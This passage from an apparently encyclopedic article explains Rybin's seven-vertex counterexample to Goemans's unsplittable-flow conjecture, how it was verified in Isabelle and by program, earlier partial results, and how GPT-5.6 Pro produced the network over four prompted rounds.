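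Rybin's network refutes both the strict and non-strict forms. Ramos and colleagues prove the result for the non-strict form and derive the strict one from it, since a routing that stays strictly below every limit also satisfies the non-strict limits. For this network, both forms permit the same four of the eight routings, because no load in any routing equals its limit.

The limit can also be measured from an arc's capacity instead of its fractional load, which gives a higher limit when the fractional flow leaves part of the capacity unused. If s-u had a capacity of 25, for example, a routing could put 40 units on it. The terminals t₁ and t₂ could then both take their free paths, at a total cost of 30. Ramos and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every capacity equal to the fractional load, so the two methods give the same limits and the bound of 60 holds for both.

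### Whether the definitions match the conjecture

Isabelle can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but a human reader has to judge whether the definitions express Goemans's conjecture. Most of the definitions are easy to judge. For example, the conditions in weak-dgg-rounding are the ones the conjecture places on load and cost.

One of the entry's closing corollaries, weak-dgg-cost-conjecture-false, states that some well-formed instance with a feasible flow has no weak-dgg-rounding. This alone does not refute the conjecture, because the general model allows "paths" to be arbitrary sets of arcs and does not require an instance to come from a graph.

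A small example, which is not in the entry, shows why this matters. It has three terminals, each with a demand of 1 and two "paths", so there are eight routings. Each routing has its own arc, and each path uses the four arcs whose routings include it. If the fractional flow sends half of each demand along each path, every arc carries 3·½ = 1.5 and has a limit of 2.5. But any routing puts all three demands on its own arc, which then carries 3, so every routing breaks a limit, whatever the costs are.

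The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem shows that this cannot happen in a network, so these sets of arcs are not the paths of any network. But the example would prove the same corollary if it were given suitable capacities and an unused ninth arc.

The disproof therefore needs two theorems from the entry. One states that Rybin's instance has no weak-dgg-rounding, and the other that its six routes are the only paths from the source to the terminals. The reader has to combine them, which is possible because both use the same lists of arcs.

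Four of the eight routings meet the load limits, including the one in which every terminal takes its paid path. This matters because the entry's lower bound of 60 would be trivially true if no routing met the limits, and the entry contains no theorem that such a routing exists.

Ramos and colleagues disclose that they used AI for "proof engineering" and add that Isabelle checked the final definitions, statements and proofs. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proofs, because Isabelle's kernel applies the same rules to every step. But a definition can be formally correct and still describe the wrong problem. The general definitions take up only about two pages, so a reader can compare them with the conjecture directly.

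### A program that finds the paths itself

Afrasyab checked the network separately with his own program, which he described in a note dated 27 July 2026, five days after Rybin's post. The program works out the paths from the list of arcs, so it does not rely on the claim that there are only six. It then checks all eight routings using exact fractions and confirms that the network is planar.

Afrasyab's note also defines a flow by the loads on arcs, whereas the Isabelle entry defines it by the amounts sent along paths. Under his definition, every vertex other than the source and the terminals must send out exactly what it receives. Rybin's flow meets this condition too, so the disproof holds under both standard definitions. Vertex u receives 24 units and sends out 14 + 10, v receives 14 and sends out 5 + 9, and w receives 9 and sends out 4 + 5.

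The note also reports much larger tests, but these concern a different network, which Afrasyab built to illustrate a general theorem about conflicts. It has 31 vertices, 45 arcs and ten terminals with three paths each, and his program checked all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routings. He also deliberately introduced errors, such as adding a bypass or removing a conflict, and the program rejected the altered networks. These tests give some reason to trust his methods, but they are not additional evidence about Rybin's instance. Afrasyab has not checked the general theorem with a proof assistant.

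The two checks could fail in different ways. A programming error could make an enumeration skip a path or apply a wrong limit, while the Isabelle proof depends on the kernel and the definitions being correct. Copying a number incorrectly from Rybin's post would affect both, but any network that passes the checks is a counterexample, even if it isn't the one Rybin posted. Afrasyab likewise bases the disproof on the finite instance and its exact verification, not on the authority of the announcement.

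Ge and colleagues verified the instance by hand, and its numbers also pass their exact test for when suitable costs exist on this network.

### Reception by specialists

Ramos and colleagues, Afrasyab, and Ge and colleagues all cite Rybin's post on X as the source of the instance. The post came with a transcript of the conversation. The paper by Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen on planar networks appeared online in a journal the same day. According to Ramos and colleagues, it still treated the conjecture as a central open question.

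Much of the early public discussion was about how the network had been found. Ge and colleagues list several questions people asked in response to the announcement, including what was special about the network's shape, why nobody had found such a small example earlier, and whether a systematic search would have been more efficient. In none of the questions they list did anyone dispute the result.

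In August, Bérczi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* that Rybin had very recently disproved the conjecture with the assistance of AI. The four work at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, and two of them had already published on a closely related rounding problem. They state the disproof as fact but do not describe checking it themselves, so their paper is evidence that researchers in the field accepted the disproof, not a further verification of it.

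Bérczi and colleagues also disproved a related conjecture by Sarah Morell and Martin Skutella, which concerns only loads. It states that some unsplittable routing always keeps the load on every arc within D of the fractional load, above or below. AI first found this counterexample too, and the researchers then simplified and verified it. Rybin's network does not disprove this conjecture, because all four of its permitted routings also meet the lower limits. Only s-u has a fractional load above 15, and every routing puts at least 15 units on that arc, so its load falls by at most 9.

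## What earlier researchers had proved and tried

Before July 2026, researchers had proved Goemans's conjecture for several classes of instances, defined by restrictions on either the demands or the network. So Rybin's counterexample must violate at least one condition of each theorem.

### Equal demands

The conjecture holds on every network if all demands are equal. The proof measures flow in units of the common demand, so that every terminal needs 1 unit, and then rounds the fractional flow to whole numbers without raising its cost.

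Suppose some arcs have loads that are not whole numbers. The difference between what enters and what leaves a vertex is always a whole number, so no vertex can touch exactly one such arc. We can therefore walk along these arcs, ignoring their directions, until we close a loop. We then add a small amount of flow to the arcs that point one way round the loop and subtract the same amount from those that point the other way, which keeps every vertex balanced. If this change raises the cost, the opposite change lowers it, so we can always choose one that does not raise the cost. We increase the size of that change until some load on the loop reaches a whole number, and then look for another loop. Each round gives at least one more arc a whole-number load, so the process ends.

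Rounding never moves a load past a whole number. A load of 2.3 ends at 2 or 3, so any increase is less than 1, which is D in these units. Because each terminal needs 1 unit, the whole-number flow consists of single-unit paths, one per terminal. It is therefore a permitted routing, and it costs no more than the fractional flow. *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds* (Morell and Skutella, 2021) cites the rounding step as a classical property of flows, stated as the fact that every fractional flow is a weighted average of such whole-number flows.

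All three demands in Rybin's network are multiples of 5, so the same rounding produces a flow in multiples of 5. But that flow may still split the 10 units for t₂, with 5 on each of its two paths, so the proof no longer gives an unsplittable routing.

### Demands that divide one another

Skutella extended the argument to demands where each divides the next, such as 5, 10 and 20. Kolliopoulos and Stein had a variant for demands that differ by factors that are powers of 2.

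Skutella's method handles the smallest demands first. In this example, it rounds all loads to multiples of 5 without raising the cost. Each terminal with a demand of 5 can then take a single path, and the method sets aside those paths and their flow. The remaining demands are multiples of 10, so the method rounds the remaining flow to multiples of 10 and assigns paths to the terminals with a demand of 10. It then repeats these steps for demands of 20.

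The first rounding adds less than 5 to any load. The second starts from a multiple of 5 and stops at a multiple of 10, so it adds at most 5. The third starts from a multiple of 10 and stops at a multiple of 20, so it adds at most 10. The total increase is less than 20, which is D. Without the divisibility condition, each rounding might add almost a full step, and the bound would be 5 + 10 + 20 = 35.

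Morell and Skutella later proved that, for demands of this kind, every fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable routings whose loads stay within D of the fractional loads.

These theorems do not apply to Rybin's network because 10 does not divide 15. Skutella's method would start by rounding the loads to multiples of 10, but a flow in multiples of 10 cannot deliver 15 units to t₁ or t₃.

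A short calculation, which is not in either paper, shows what would happen if the demands on this network were 20, 10 and 20. Let a, b and c be the free flows to t₁, t₂ and t₃. For t₁ and t₂ to conflict on s-u, their combined demand of 30 must exceed a + b + 20, so a + b < 10. The conflict between t₂ and t₃ on v-w likewise requires b + c < 10. The free shares then add up to

a/20 + b/10 + c/20 = (a + b)/20 + (b + c)/20 < 1.

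A counterexample on this network must have all three conflicts, and its free shares must add up to more than 1. With these demands, both conditions cannot hold at once, as Skutella's theorem implies.

In 2007, Martens, Salazar and Skutella tried to avoid the restriction by letting the demands vary. They wrote every fractional flow as a weighted average of unsplittable routings in which each demand may differ from its original value by a factor of up to 2, as long as it averages to that value. In Rybin's network, for example, t₂ could receive 7.5 units with weight 2/3 and 15 units with weight 1/3. These amounts average to 10, and both divide 15. As Traub and colleagues noted, this result differs from Goemans's conjecture only in altering the demands. The counterexample therefore shows that no refinement of the method can keep the original demands on all networks.

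### Networks with two layers

Another early case comes from scheduling. Cho and Wein explain how a method by Shmoys and Tardos proves the conjecture for two-layer networks, in which arcs run from the source to a first layer of vertices and from there to the terminals. The first-layer vertices represent machines, the terminals represent jobs, and the demands are processing times. A fractional flow may divide a job among several machines, while an unsplittable routing gives each job to one machine.

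For each machine, the method lists the parts of jobs that the fractional flow puts there, longest jobs first. It then packs them in that order into bins that each hold job shares adding up to 1. Suppose a machine receives half of a 10-hour job, 0.8 of an 8-hour job, half of a 6-hour job and 0.9 of a 4-hour job, for a total of 18 hours.

| Bin | Contents | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 of the 10-hour job, 0.5 of the 8-hour job | 9 |
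| 2 | 0.3 of the 8-hour job, 0.5 of the 6-hour job, 0.2 of the 4-hour job | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 of the 4-hour job | 2.8 |

The method next assigns every job to a bin that contains part of it, with at most one job per bin. This is a matching problem between jobs and bins. In such problems, the lowest-cost whole assignment costs no more than any fractional one, so the total cost does not rise.

The order of packing limits the load. A job chosen from bin 2 takes at most 8 hours, less than the 9 hours of work in bin 1. A job chosen from bin 3 takes 4 hours, less than the 6.2 hours in bin 2. The job from bin 1 has no earlier bin to limit its length, but it adds at most D. In the example, the machine works at most 10 + 8 + 4 = 22 hours, below the limit of 18 + 10 = 28.

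The proof requires each path to cross only one arc where terminals compete for capacity, the arc from the source to a machine. In Rybin's network, the free path to t₂ crosses three such arcs, so a choice of paths that works for one arc may not work for another.

### Series-parallel networks

Series-parallel digraphs can have much longer paths. Each has a start vertex and an end vertex, and the simplest is a single arc from the start to the end. Any two can be joined in series, so that the end of the first becomes the start of the second, or in parallel, so that they share both their start and their end. Every larger series-parallel digraph is built by repeating these two steps.

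Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved the conjecture for all such networks. Their theorem also allows shipments to have different sources, and it guarantees that every load differs from the fractional load by less than D. They called it the first proof of Goemans's conjecture for a non-trivial class of digraphs, evidently not counting the two-layer case.

Their proof begins by exchanging flow between shipments without changing the total load on any arc. Suppose three shipments of 10 units each run from the same start to the same end over two parallel arcs, and each is split evenly between them. Each arc then carries 15 units. An exchange can put the first shipment entirely on one arc and the second entirely on the other, leaving only the third split and both loads at 15. Sending all of the third shipment over either arc then gives loads of 20 and 10, a change of 5 on each arc.

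In general, such exchanges leave at most two divided shipments in each part of the network that the joining steps produce, including each single arc. Making those two shipments whole changes a load by at most 2D. A longer argument lowers this bound to less than D.

Rybin's network allows no exchanges, because each of its six paths ends with an arc that no other path uses. The arc loads therefore determine how much each terminal receives along each path, and all three terminals remain divided across the arc u-v. A series-parallel network would allow at most two, so Rybin's network is not series-parallel.

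The shape of the network leads to the same conclusion. If we ignore the directions of the arcs, t₁ connects only to s and v, t₂ only to s and w, and t₃ only to u and w. Replacing each terminal and its two arcs with a single line gives the lines s-v, s-w and u-w. Together with s-u, u-v and v-w, they join every pair of the vertices s, u, v and w, forming the complete graph on four vertices, K₄. A series-parallel digraph never contains K₄ in this way, so Rybin's network cannot be series-parallel or even part of a larger series-parallel digraph.

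### Planar networks

Rybin's network is planar. Afrasyab's program confirmed this through the reduction to K₄, which can be drawn without crossings as a triangle with the fourth vertex inside. The network is also acyclic, so no route along its arcs returns to its starting point.

Traub and colleagues had proved two theorems for planar acyclic networks:

- For every fractional flow, some unsplittable routing keeps the load on every arc within D of the fractional load, above and below. This theorem does not limit the cost.
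- For every fractional flow and all nonnegative arc costs, some unsplittable routing costs no more than the fractional flow and keeps every load within 2D of the fractional load.

Both proofs start by dividing the flow into paths that do not cross in the drawing and numbering them in order around the source. This limits how paths to different terminals can alternate. If paths 1 and 3 lead to t₁, for example, then paths 2 and 4 cannot both lead to t₂. This structure let Traub and colleagues turn the choice of paths into a balancing problem, which they solved repeatedly, removing paths until each terminal had only one left.

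Rybin's network satisfies both theorems, as two of its eight routings show:

| Arc | Fractional load | Load with only t₁ on its free path | Load with t₁ and t₂ on free paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-u | 24 | 30 | 40 |
| u-v | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| v-w | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| s-t₁ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| v-t₁ | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| s-t₂ | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| w-t₂ | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| u-t₃ | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| w-t₃ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | 58 | 60 | 30 |

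The routing with only t₁ on its free path changes no load by more than 10, so it satisfies the first theorem, where D is 15. It costs 60, but that theorem doesn't limit cost. The routing with t₁ and t₂ on their free paths costs only 30 and changes no load by more than 16, so it satisfies the second theorem, which allows a change of 30. The routing with all three terminals on free paths also satisfies the second theorem, since it costs nothing and changes no load by more than 26.

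Afrasyab noted that the conjecture is false even for planar acyclic networks, since the counterexample is one. Traub and colleagues had called their theorems a further positive sign for the conjecture.

Rybin's first prompt, which Ge and colleagues reproduce, asked for a counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case". The conjecture was also still open for planar networks, because the planar theorem with costs allows twice the load increase that the conjecture does. The counterexample GPT-5.6 Pro found is planar, so it settled that case too.

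### Why the 1999 algorithm does not control cost

Like the proof for equal demands, the algorithm of Dinitz and colleagues pushes flow round loops, but it cannot choose the cheaper direction. The table shows the effect in a run by hand on Rybin's network, using one sequence of loops that the algorithm may choose. At the start no terminal can move, because no arc into a terminal carries that terminal's full demand. The costs include the flow of terminals that have already moved back to the source.

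| Loop | Arcs that lose flow | Arcs that gain flow | Amount | Cost afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s-t₁, v-w, w-t₂ | v-t₁, s-t₂ | 4 | 62 | t₂ takes its paid path |
| 2 | u-v, v-w, w-t₃ | u-t₃ | 5 | 72 | t₃ takes its paid path |
| 3, first option | s-t₁ | s-u, u-v, v-t₁ | 6 | 60 | t₁ takes its free path |
| 3, second option | s-u, u-v, v-t₁ | s-t₁ | 9 | 90 | t₁ takes its paid path |

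Before the third loop, t₁ receives 6 units on its paid path and 9 on its free path. The algorithm may start its search along either path, and it moves flow from the path it follows forwards to the other. It ignores costs when choosing where to start, so the final routing may cost 60 or 90.

The first loop shows why reversing direction does not help. It moves flow from an arc that costs 2 per unit to one that costs 3, so each unit moved raises the cost by 1. Pushing flow the other way would lower the cost but add flow to v-w. Two terminals still lie beyond that arc and might both cross it later, but the proof of the load limit allows only one crossing after an arc gains flow. With equal demands, both directions are safe because no load can exceed the next whole number.

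Morell and Skutella found a one-page proof of the 1999 theorem that works in the opposite order. It starts from any unsplittable routing, however overloaded, and moves terminals to new paths one at a time. A terminal may move to a path if every arc on that path carries at most its fractional load before the move. Because the terminal adds at most D to each arc, no arc on the path then exceeds its fractional load by more than D.

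This proof also does not take costs into account. Suppose all three terminals in Rybin's network start on their free paths, at a cost of 0. The arc s-t₁ is empty, so t₁ can move to it, and t₂ can then move to s-t₂. The load on s-u is now 15, below its fractional load of 24, and u-t₃ is empty, so t₃ can move to its paid path too. The final routing costs 90. The routing before the last move was already permitted and cost 60, but the procedure moves every terminal in turn without comparing costs.

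### Attempts at a general proof

Cho and Wein, two students at MIT, tried to extend the scheduling proof from two layers to three in a final project for a course, so that each path would cross two arcs on which terminals compete. They also wrote down what had failed.

They wanted to divide the load on every arc into bins, as before, and match terminals to paths. But each path would now need a place in two bins. They called this "fork matching" and found an example in which the cheapest whole solution costs far more than a fractional one. In the example, one terminal has a cheap path and a very expensive one, and the cheap path conflicts with all three paths open to a second terminal. If the second terminal divides its demand equally among its three paths, the first can send a third of its demand along the cheap path. If both must choose a single path, the first has to take the expensive one.

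This example did not disprove the conjecture, because Cho and Wein had not derived it from an actual network. They concluded that a proof would have to use structure that only real networks have. Rybin's network shows that this structure is not enough in general, since its free paths conflict when each terminal must use only one but are compatible when terminals can split their demands. The network does not settle the three-layer case, because two of its free paths have four arcs.

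Cho and Wein also proved that a family of methods must fail, even without costs. These methods first divide each terminal's demand among certain paths and then choose one of those paths. In their example, two terminals each have a demand of 1 and send a third of it along each of three paths. Every path to the first terminal shares an arc with every path to the second. No arc carries more than 2/3, so the limit is 5/3, but any choice from these paths puts 2 units on some arc. The 1999 theorem guarantees a permitted routing, which must use a path that the original division left empty. Cho and Wein say that Goemans already knew of this obstacle. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with k terminals, in which every such choice exceeds the fractional load on some arc by k/2 times D.

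In Rybin's network, the fractional flow already uses all six paths, so this obstacle does not arise.

At the end of their project, Cho and Wein suggested looking for loops in the 1999 algorithm that never raise the total cost, but they had no time to try it. No rule for choosing loops can work on every network, because the algorithm always returns a permitted routing, and in Rybin's network every permitted routing costs more than the fractional flow.

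Most other published work also aimed to prove special cases or weaker guarantees. As late as October 2025, Swamy and colleagues were developing a general way to add a cost guarantee to rounding methods that lack one, though with a larger change in the loads. Du and Kolliopoulos had run computer experiments, but these tested approximation algorithms for the routing problem.

Ge and colleagues think a person could have found a counterexample by systematically adding arcs to small networks. They suggest that a few failures could easily have discouraged anyone who tried this while nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. They cite no researcher who started such a search and gave up, so this is a guess about why the counterexample took so long to find.

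### Ring loading

Researchers already knew that some instances of a related problem, ring loading, need an allowance larger than D, even without costs. In ring loading, the network is an undirected cycle, and each shipment has its own starting point and destination. As in Rybin's network, every shipment has exactly two possible paths, here clockwise and anticlockwise.

*Pinning on Tight Cuts*, by Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg, summarizes the known bounds. Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler proved that an allowance of 1.5D is always enough and found that some instances need at least 1.01D. Skutella later raised the lower bound to 1.1D, and Däubel reduced the upper bound to 1.3D. For outerplanar graphs, which can be drawn with every vertex on the outer boundary, Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg proved that 2D is always enough and that anything below 4D/3 is not always enough.

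These instances do not contradict the 1999 theorem, which requires all shipments to start at the same source.

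## How GPT-5.6 Pro found the network

Rybin posted the network on X on 22 July 2026, with a public transcript of the conversation that produced it. He is a mathematician from the Russian city of Nizhny Tagil and a co-founder of the AI company Autokernel. The news site Life.ru reported in *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026) that he graduated in mathematics from HSE University, went on to the Chinese University of Hong Kong and had already done research in combinatorics and optimization. According to Nikitas, Rybin had spent many weeks on the problem before turning to ChatGPT.

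The fullest account of the conversation comes from Ge and colleagues, who reproduced Rybin's four prompts word for word and analysed the answers.

| Round | Rybin's request | Reasoning time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "do a breakthrough" and find a structured counterexample | about 53 minutes | several designs, none of which worked |
| 2 | "continue research and find a complete unconditional counterexample" | about 89 minutes | partial results |
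| 3 | continue, with "a clear strategy obtained from deeper understanding of the problem structure" | about 94 minutes | partial results |
| 4 | no more partial results, "finish with a complete unconditional counterexample" | about 88 minutes | the seven-vertex network |

The reasoning times add up to 324 minutes, or nearly five and a half hours. The prompts total 58 words, by PCWPlus's count, and no prompt mentions a candidate network, a number or a method of proof.

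### Round one: modules and a test

In the first round, GPT-5.6 Pro mostly tried to build a complete network from small modules, each meant to force one conflict. It also worked out a test for whether a candidate was a counterexample.

The test starts with a network, its demands and one fractional flow. It lists the flow's load on each arc and does the same for every permitted routing. A linear program then checks whether the fractional flow's list is a weighted average of the routings' lists. If it is, no arc costs can produce a counterexample. If it isn't, the surface separating the flow's list from the others gives arc costs at which the fractional flow is cheaper than every permitted routing.

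Some of those costs may be negative, which the conjecture does not allow. On an acyclic network, this can always be fixed by numbering the vertices so that every arc runs from a lower number to a higher one, then adding to each arc's cost the difference between the numbers at its ends. In Rybin's network, for example, s, u, v and w could be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every terminal 4. The cost per unit then rises by 4 on both the direct arc to t₁ and the free path to t₁, whose three arcs go up by 1, 1 and 2.

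The same happens at every terminal, since the differences along a path add up to the difference between its two ends. Every plan delivers the same demands, so every plan's cost rises by the same amount and the gap between any two plans doesn't change. Adding a large enough multiple of these differences makes all the costs nonnegative. Afrasyab uses this kind of shift to set the costs in his own networks.

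The test therefore covers all possible costs at once, leaving only the network, the demands and the fractional flow to guess. GPT-5.6 Pro applied the test to 7,248 small layered instances and 378 larger random acyclic graphs and found no counterexample.

These failures were weak evidence for the conjecture. Each instance tests one choice of demands and flow, and a network that gives no counterexample with one choice may give one with another. Ge and colleagues estimate that even on Rybin's network, only about one in 1.2 million combinations of demands, flows and costs gives a counterexample. GPT-5.6 Pro had better odds because it did not have to guess the costs, although it also had to guess the network.

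The layered instances may also have had the wrong shape. In the usual definition of a layered network, each arc leads from one layer to the next, so all paths to a given terminal have the same number of arcs. Rybin's network has both a one-arc path and a three-arc path to t₁. A search limited to layered networks could have found it only in a larger form, with extra vertices added along the shorter paths.

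### How unplanned paths ruin a design

The modules failed because joining them created unplanned paths, as the following example shows. It is adapted from a schematic in Chugani's article for DataCamp, a data-science education site.

Three terminals each need 10 units. Each has a paid path, a direct arc from the source that costs 30 for the full demand. Each also has a free path along two of three shared roads, called A, B and C.

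| Terminal | Planned free path |
|---|---|
| first | A, then B |
| second | A, then C |
| third | B, then C |

The fractional flow sends 4 units to each terminal on its free path and 6 on its paid path. This costs 6/10 of 30, or 18, per terminal, for a total of 54. Each road is on two free paths and carries 8 units, so its limit is 18. Any two terminals' free paths share a road, which would carry 20 units if both terminals used only their free paths. At least two of the three terminals must therefore use their paid paths, at a cost of 30 each. By this calculation, the conjecture fails because the total is at least 60, which is more than 54.

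Turning the roads into arcs in a graph causes a problem because the arcs need links between them. The third terminal's free path needs a link from the source to the start of B, and the first terminal's free path needs a link from the end of B to the first terminal. Together with B, these two links form a new free path to the first terminal that skips A.

The first terminal can now take B alone while the second takes A and C. Each road carries only 10 units, and so does each link on the two routes, where the limit is at least 14. The third terminal's route accounts for the entire cost of this permitted routing, which is 30, compared with 54 for the fractional flow.

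In the language of Afrasyab's note, the first terminal has borrowed the start of another terminal's path. The second and third terminals can do the same, since each can reach C through A, through B, or through A and then B. The design listed six paths, including those with a cost, but the graph has eleven, so there are 3·4·4 = 48 unsplittable routings instead of 8.

A designer cannot block an unplanned path by adjusting the fractional flow, because every arc's limit is its fractional load plus D, which leaves room for any one terminal's full demand. Only the demands of other terminals can block the path.

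Charging for the path does not work here either. Suppose the link from the source to B costs c per unit. The fractional flow sends 4 units over this link for the third terminal, so the flow's total cost rises to 54 + 4c. The routing that takes the unplanned path now costs 30 + 10c, which is more than 54 + 4c only if c is greater than 4. But the routing in which only the first terminal travels free, by its planned path over A and B, still costs 60, which is more than 54 + 4c only if c is less than 1.5. So no charge on this link makes both routings more expensive than the fractional flow.

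Unplanned paths remained a difficulty even with Rybin's network to work from. Afrasyab later found a way to join modules that produces any chosen set of conflicts and accounts for every path in the graph, but it needs an additional terminal for each conflict. When he used such modules to make fractional flows cheaper than unsplittable routings, the additional terminals could use parts of other terminals' free paths once the allowance was large enough. With three main terminals, the cost gap disappears by the time the allowance reaches three quarters of D, so those networks do not disprove the conjecture.

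### Rounds two and three: partial results

GPT-5.6 Pro's test counted every path in the assembled graph, so it rejected designs that only seemed to work. This mattered because Rybin's prompts offered no mathematical corrections. Each of the first three rounds gave him partial results, and after each one he asked the model to keep looking.

In the second and third rounds, GPT-5.6 Pro began to develop some theory from its repeated failures. It showed that no counterexample can have equal demands, regardless of the network. Specialists already knew this, because a classical rounding argument proves the conjecture when all demands are equal, but the result ruled out a natural type of design. The example with roads A, B and C has three demands of 10, so it could not have worked however its roads were connected.

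GPT-5.6 Pro also explained why one of its own designs, built around two terminals, could not succeed. Ge and colleagues take the two findings together as a hint, though not a proof, that a counterexample would need several unequal demands and an obstacle involving the whole network. Rybin's network, which needs all three of its conflicts, fits that description.

### Round four: the network and three inequalities

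The network from the fourth round has the same three conflicts as the example with the roads. The arcs s-u, u-v and v-w replace A, B and C and form a single line. There is only one way to reach each point on the line, so the network has no unplanned paths.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the free path to t₂, which needs the first and third arcs, must also cross the second. Its fractional flow raises the limit on the second arc, which makes it harder for t₁ and t₃ to conflict.

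If each terminal on the line needs 10 units and receives 4 of them free, arc u-v carries 12 units and its limit is 22. Terminals t₁ and t₃ can then both go free, because their combined load of 20 is within the limit, so they no longer conflict. This comparison, which is not part of the conversation, shows why a line of shared arcs needs unequal demands.

GPT-5.6 Pro kept the demands unequal but treated the two end terminals, t₁ and t₃, alike. With their demand as the unit, it set

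d₁ = d₃ = 1 and d₂ = β, where β ≤ 1.

GPT-5.6 Pro wrote r for the free share of t₁ and t₃ and q for the free share of t₂. The network can have nine separate quantities: three demands, three free flows and three nonzero arc costs. Only β, r and q remain, because the network is symmetric and GPT-5.6 Pro set the arc costs so that sending a terminal's full demand along its non-free path costs the same for all three terminals.

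The conflicts then become conditions on these three numbers. If t₁ and t₂ both go free, the load on s-u is 1 + β, plus 1 for t₃, which crosses that arc on either path. The fractional load is r + βq + 1 and the allowance is 1. The load exceeds the limit if

1 + β + 1 > r + βq + 1 + 1,

which simplifies to β(1 − q) > r. The conflict between t₂ and t₃ on v-w leads to the same inequality. On u-v, t₁ and t₃ together put 2 units on an arc whose limit is 2r + βq + 1, so they conflict if 2r + βq < 1. Finally, the free shares have to add up to more than 1.

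In Rybin's network β is 10/15 = 2/3, r is 5/15 = 1/3 and q is 4/10 = 2/5.

| Inequality | What it ensures | With Rybin's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| β(1 − q) > r | t₂ conflicts with both t₁ and t₃ | 2/5 > 1/3 |
| 2r + βq < 1 | t₁ conflicts with t₃ | 14/15 < 1 |
| 2r + q > 1 | the free shares add up to more than 1 | 16/15 > 1 |

In units of flow, the first two rows require that the paid flow to t₂ (6 units) exceed the free flow to each end terminal (5 units), and that the total free flow (14 units) stay below D (15 units).

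The inequalities also limit the demand of t₂. If β = 1, the second and third contradict each other. The third also gives 1 − q < 2r, and combining this with the first gives r < β(1 − q) < 2βr, so β must be greater than 1/2. In the symmetric version of the network, the demand of t₂ must therefore be more than half the demand of each end terminal, but less than the full demand.

Once β is 2/3 and q is 2/5, the third inequality requires r > 3/10 and the second requires r < 11/30. For demands of 15, the free flow to each end terminal must therefore lie between 4.5 and 5.5 units, and 5 is the only whole number in that range. A demand of 15 is also the smallest that makes all the flows for these fractions whole numbers.

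GPT-5.6 Pro presented the three inequalities as sufficient for a counterexample. Ge and colleagues later proved, as part of a complete set of conditions for this network, that the inequalities are also necessary in the symmetric case. In that case, the network is therefore a counterexample exactly when all three hold.

### The missing step

The public conversation does not show how GPT-5.6 Pro chose the final graph. The reported tests had all failed and the partial results did not specify the graph's shape, but the model's fourth answer gave the seven-vertex network.

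Ge and colleagues suggest that repeated failures gradually narrowed the promising designs to a few, including this network. That is possible, but the recorded results do little to support it. Ruling out equal demands restricts the demand values but not the arrangement of arcs, and the failed two-terminal design at most suggests using more terminals. Many networks with three terminals and unequal demands would have remained.

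The problem of unplanned paths is a more direct clue because it concerns the network's shape. A designer who wanted to eliminate them might well try putting all the shared arcs on one line, then consider where each terminal's paid path should leave it. There are only a few possibilities. GPT-5.6 Pro may have reasoned this way, run a further search that it did not describe, or tried the line for some unrelated reason. The finished network fits all these explanations equally well.

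The fourth answer also gave no reason for its choice of costs, which were positive on three arcs and zero on the other six. Ge and colleagues later proved that allowing costs on the other six arcs would not make any more fractional flows on this network counterexamples.

They also note that readers cannot check from the transcript how rigorously the model derived its inequalities. These gaps do not affect the disproof, but they limit what other researchers can learn from the conversation about finding other counterexamples.

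### Between blind search and theory

Ge and colleagues place the conversation somewhere between brute-force search and a construction guided by theory. They think GPT-5.6 Pro stayed close to brute force while looking for a network and became analytical once it had one, and they are most impressed by how quickly it switched. The model kept searching through a long run of failures, retained a few useful restrictions, and then reduced the successful network to a small algebraic problem.

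The second half of this reading is well supported. The fourth answer contains the symmetry, the three inequalities and the equal costs, and the inequalities turned out to be exact. A blind search through whole numbers would not have needed them.

The conversation shows that brute force came first, but not that it produced the network. The broad search GPT-5.6 Pro ran in round one found nothing, and no recorded step connects it to the final graph. Even the modules of round one were attempts at deliberate design, and they failed because of how they fitted together, not because they lacked an idea.

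Ge and colleagues add that a person could in principle have carried out each step, but would have found it much harder to sustain such breadth and persistence. GPT-5.6 Pro did all the work in one afternoon's worth of reasoning. The 7,626 tests in round one used small linear programs, and a researcher with a script could have run far more. But designing modules, discovering why they failed, proving restrictions and starting again would have taken a person much longer, with no assurance that a counterexample existed.

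### Rybin's part and the model's

News reports divided the credit differently. The headlines of Nikitas's article and PCWPlus credit ChatGPT with refuting the conjecture, while Life.ru's credits a mathematician from Nizhny Tagil who did it "with ChatGPT". Researchers usually name the network after Rybin and mention that it came from the model. Afrasyab, for instance, refers to Rybin's triangle but describes it as the product of a GPT-5.6 Pro investigation.

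As far as the transcript shows, the mathematics came from the model. GPT-5.6 Pro designed the modules, set up the test, proved the partial results and produced the network with its demands, flow and costs. Rybin's prompts contain no lemma, example or failed attempt from his weeks of earlier work. Some specialists have said that he disproved the conjecture with the assistance of AI, which understates what the model did.

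The result nevertheless depended on several of Rybin's decisions. He picked a problem that specialists cared about and that a single small example could settle. He asked for a counterexample when most published work was aimed at proving the conjecture, and his earlier weeks on the problem may have encouraged him to do so. He also kept pressing after the first three answers, which gave partial results but no counterexample.

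It is unclear whether his wording mattered. He asked for a different way of working only in the third prompt, and the network appeared one round later. But his second and fourth prompts were little more than instructions to continue, and such instructions alone might have been enough. One successful conversation is too little evidence to settle this or to show how often the same four prompts would lead to a counterexample.

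Rybin said the result did not mean AI would soon make mathematicians redundant, PCWPlus reported. Its article notes that one example is enough to disprove a conjecture, and that AI systems able to examine many possibilities for hours are particularly well suited to such searches. According to the article, human experts must still recognize which problems matter, check the answer and explain where it fits. Ge and colleagues propose a similar division, in which AI works quickly through cases and people turn the results into general principles.

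The division between human and AI work on Rybin's network is less clear. The researchers who verified it in Isabelle used AI to help write the proof, and Ge and colleagues gave their own theory to GPT-5.6 Pro to look for more counterexamples.

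## Which shortcuts and numbers make the network work

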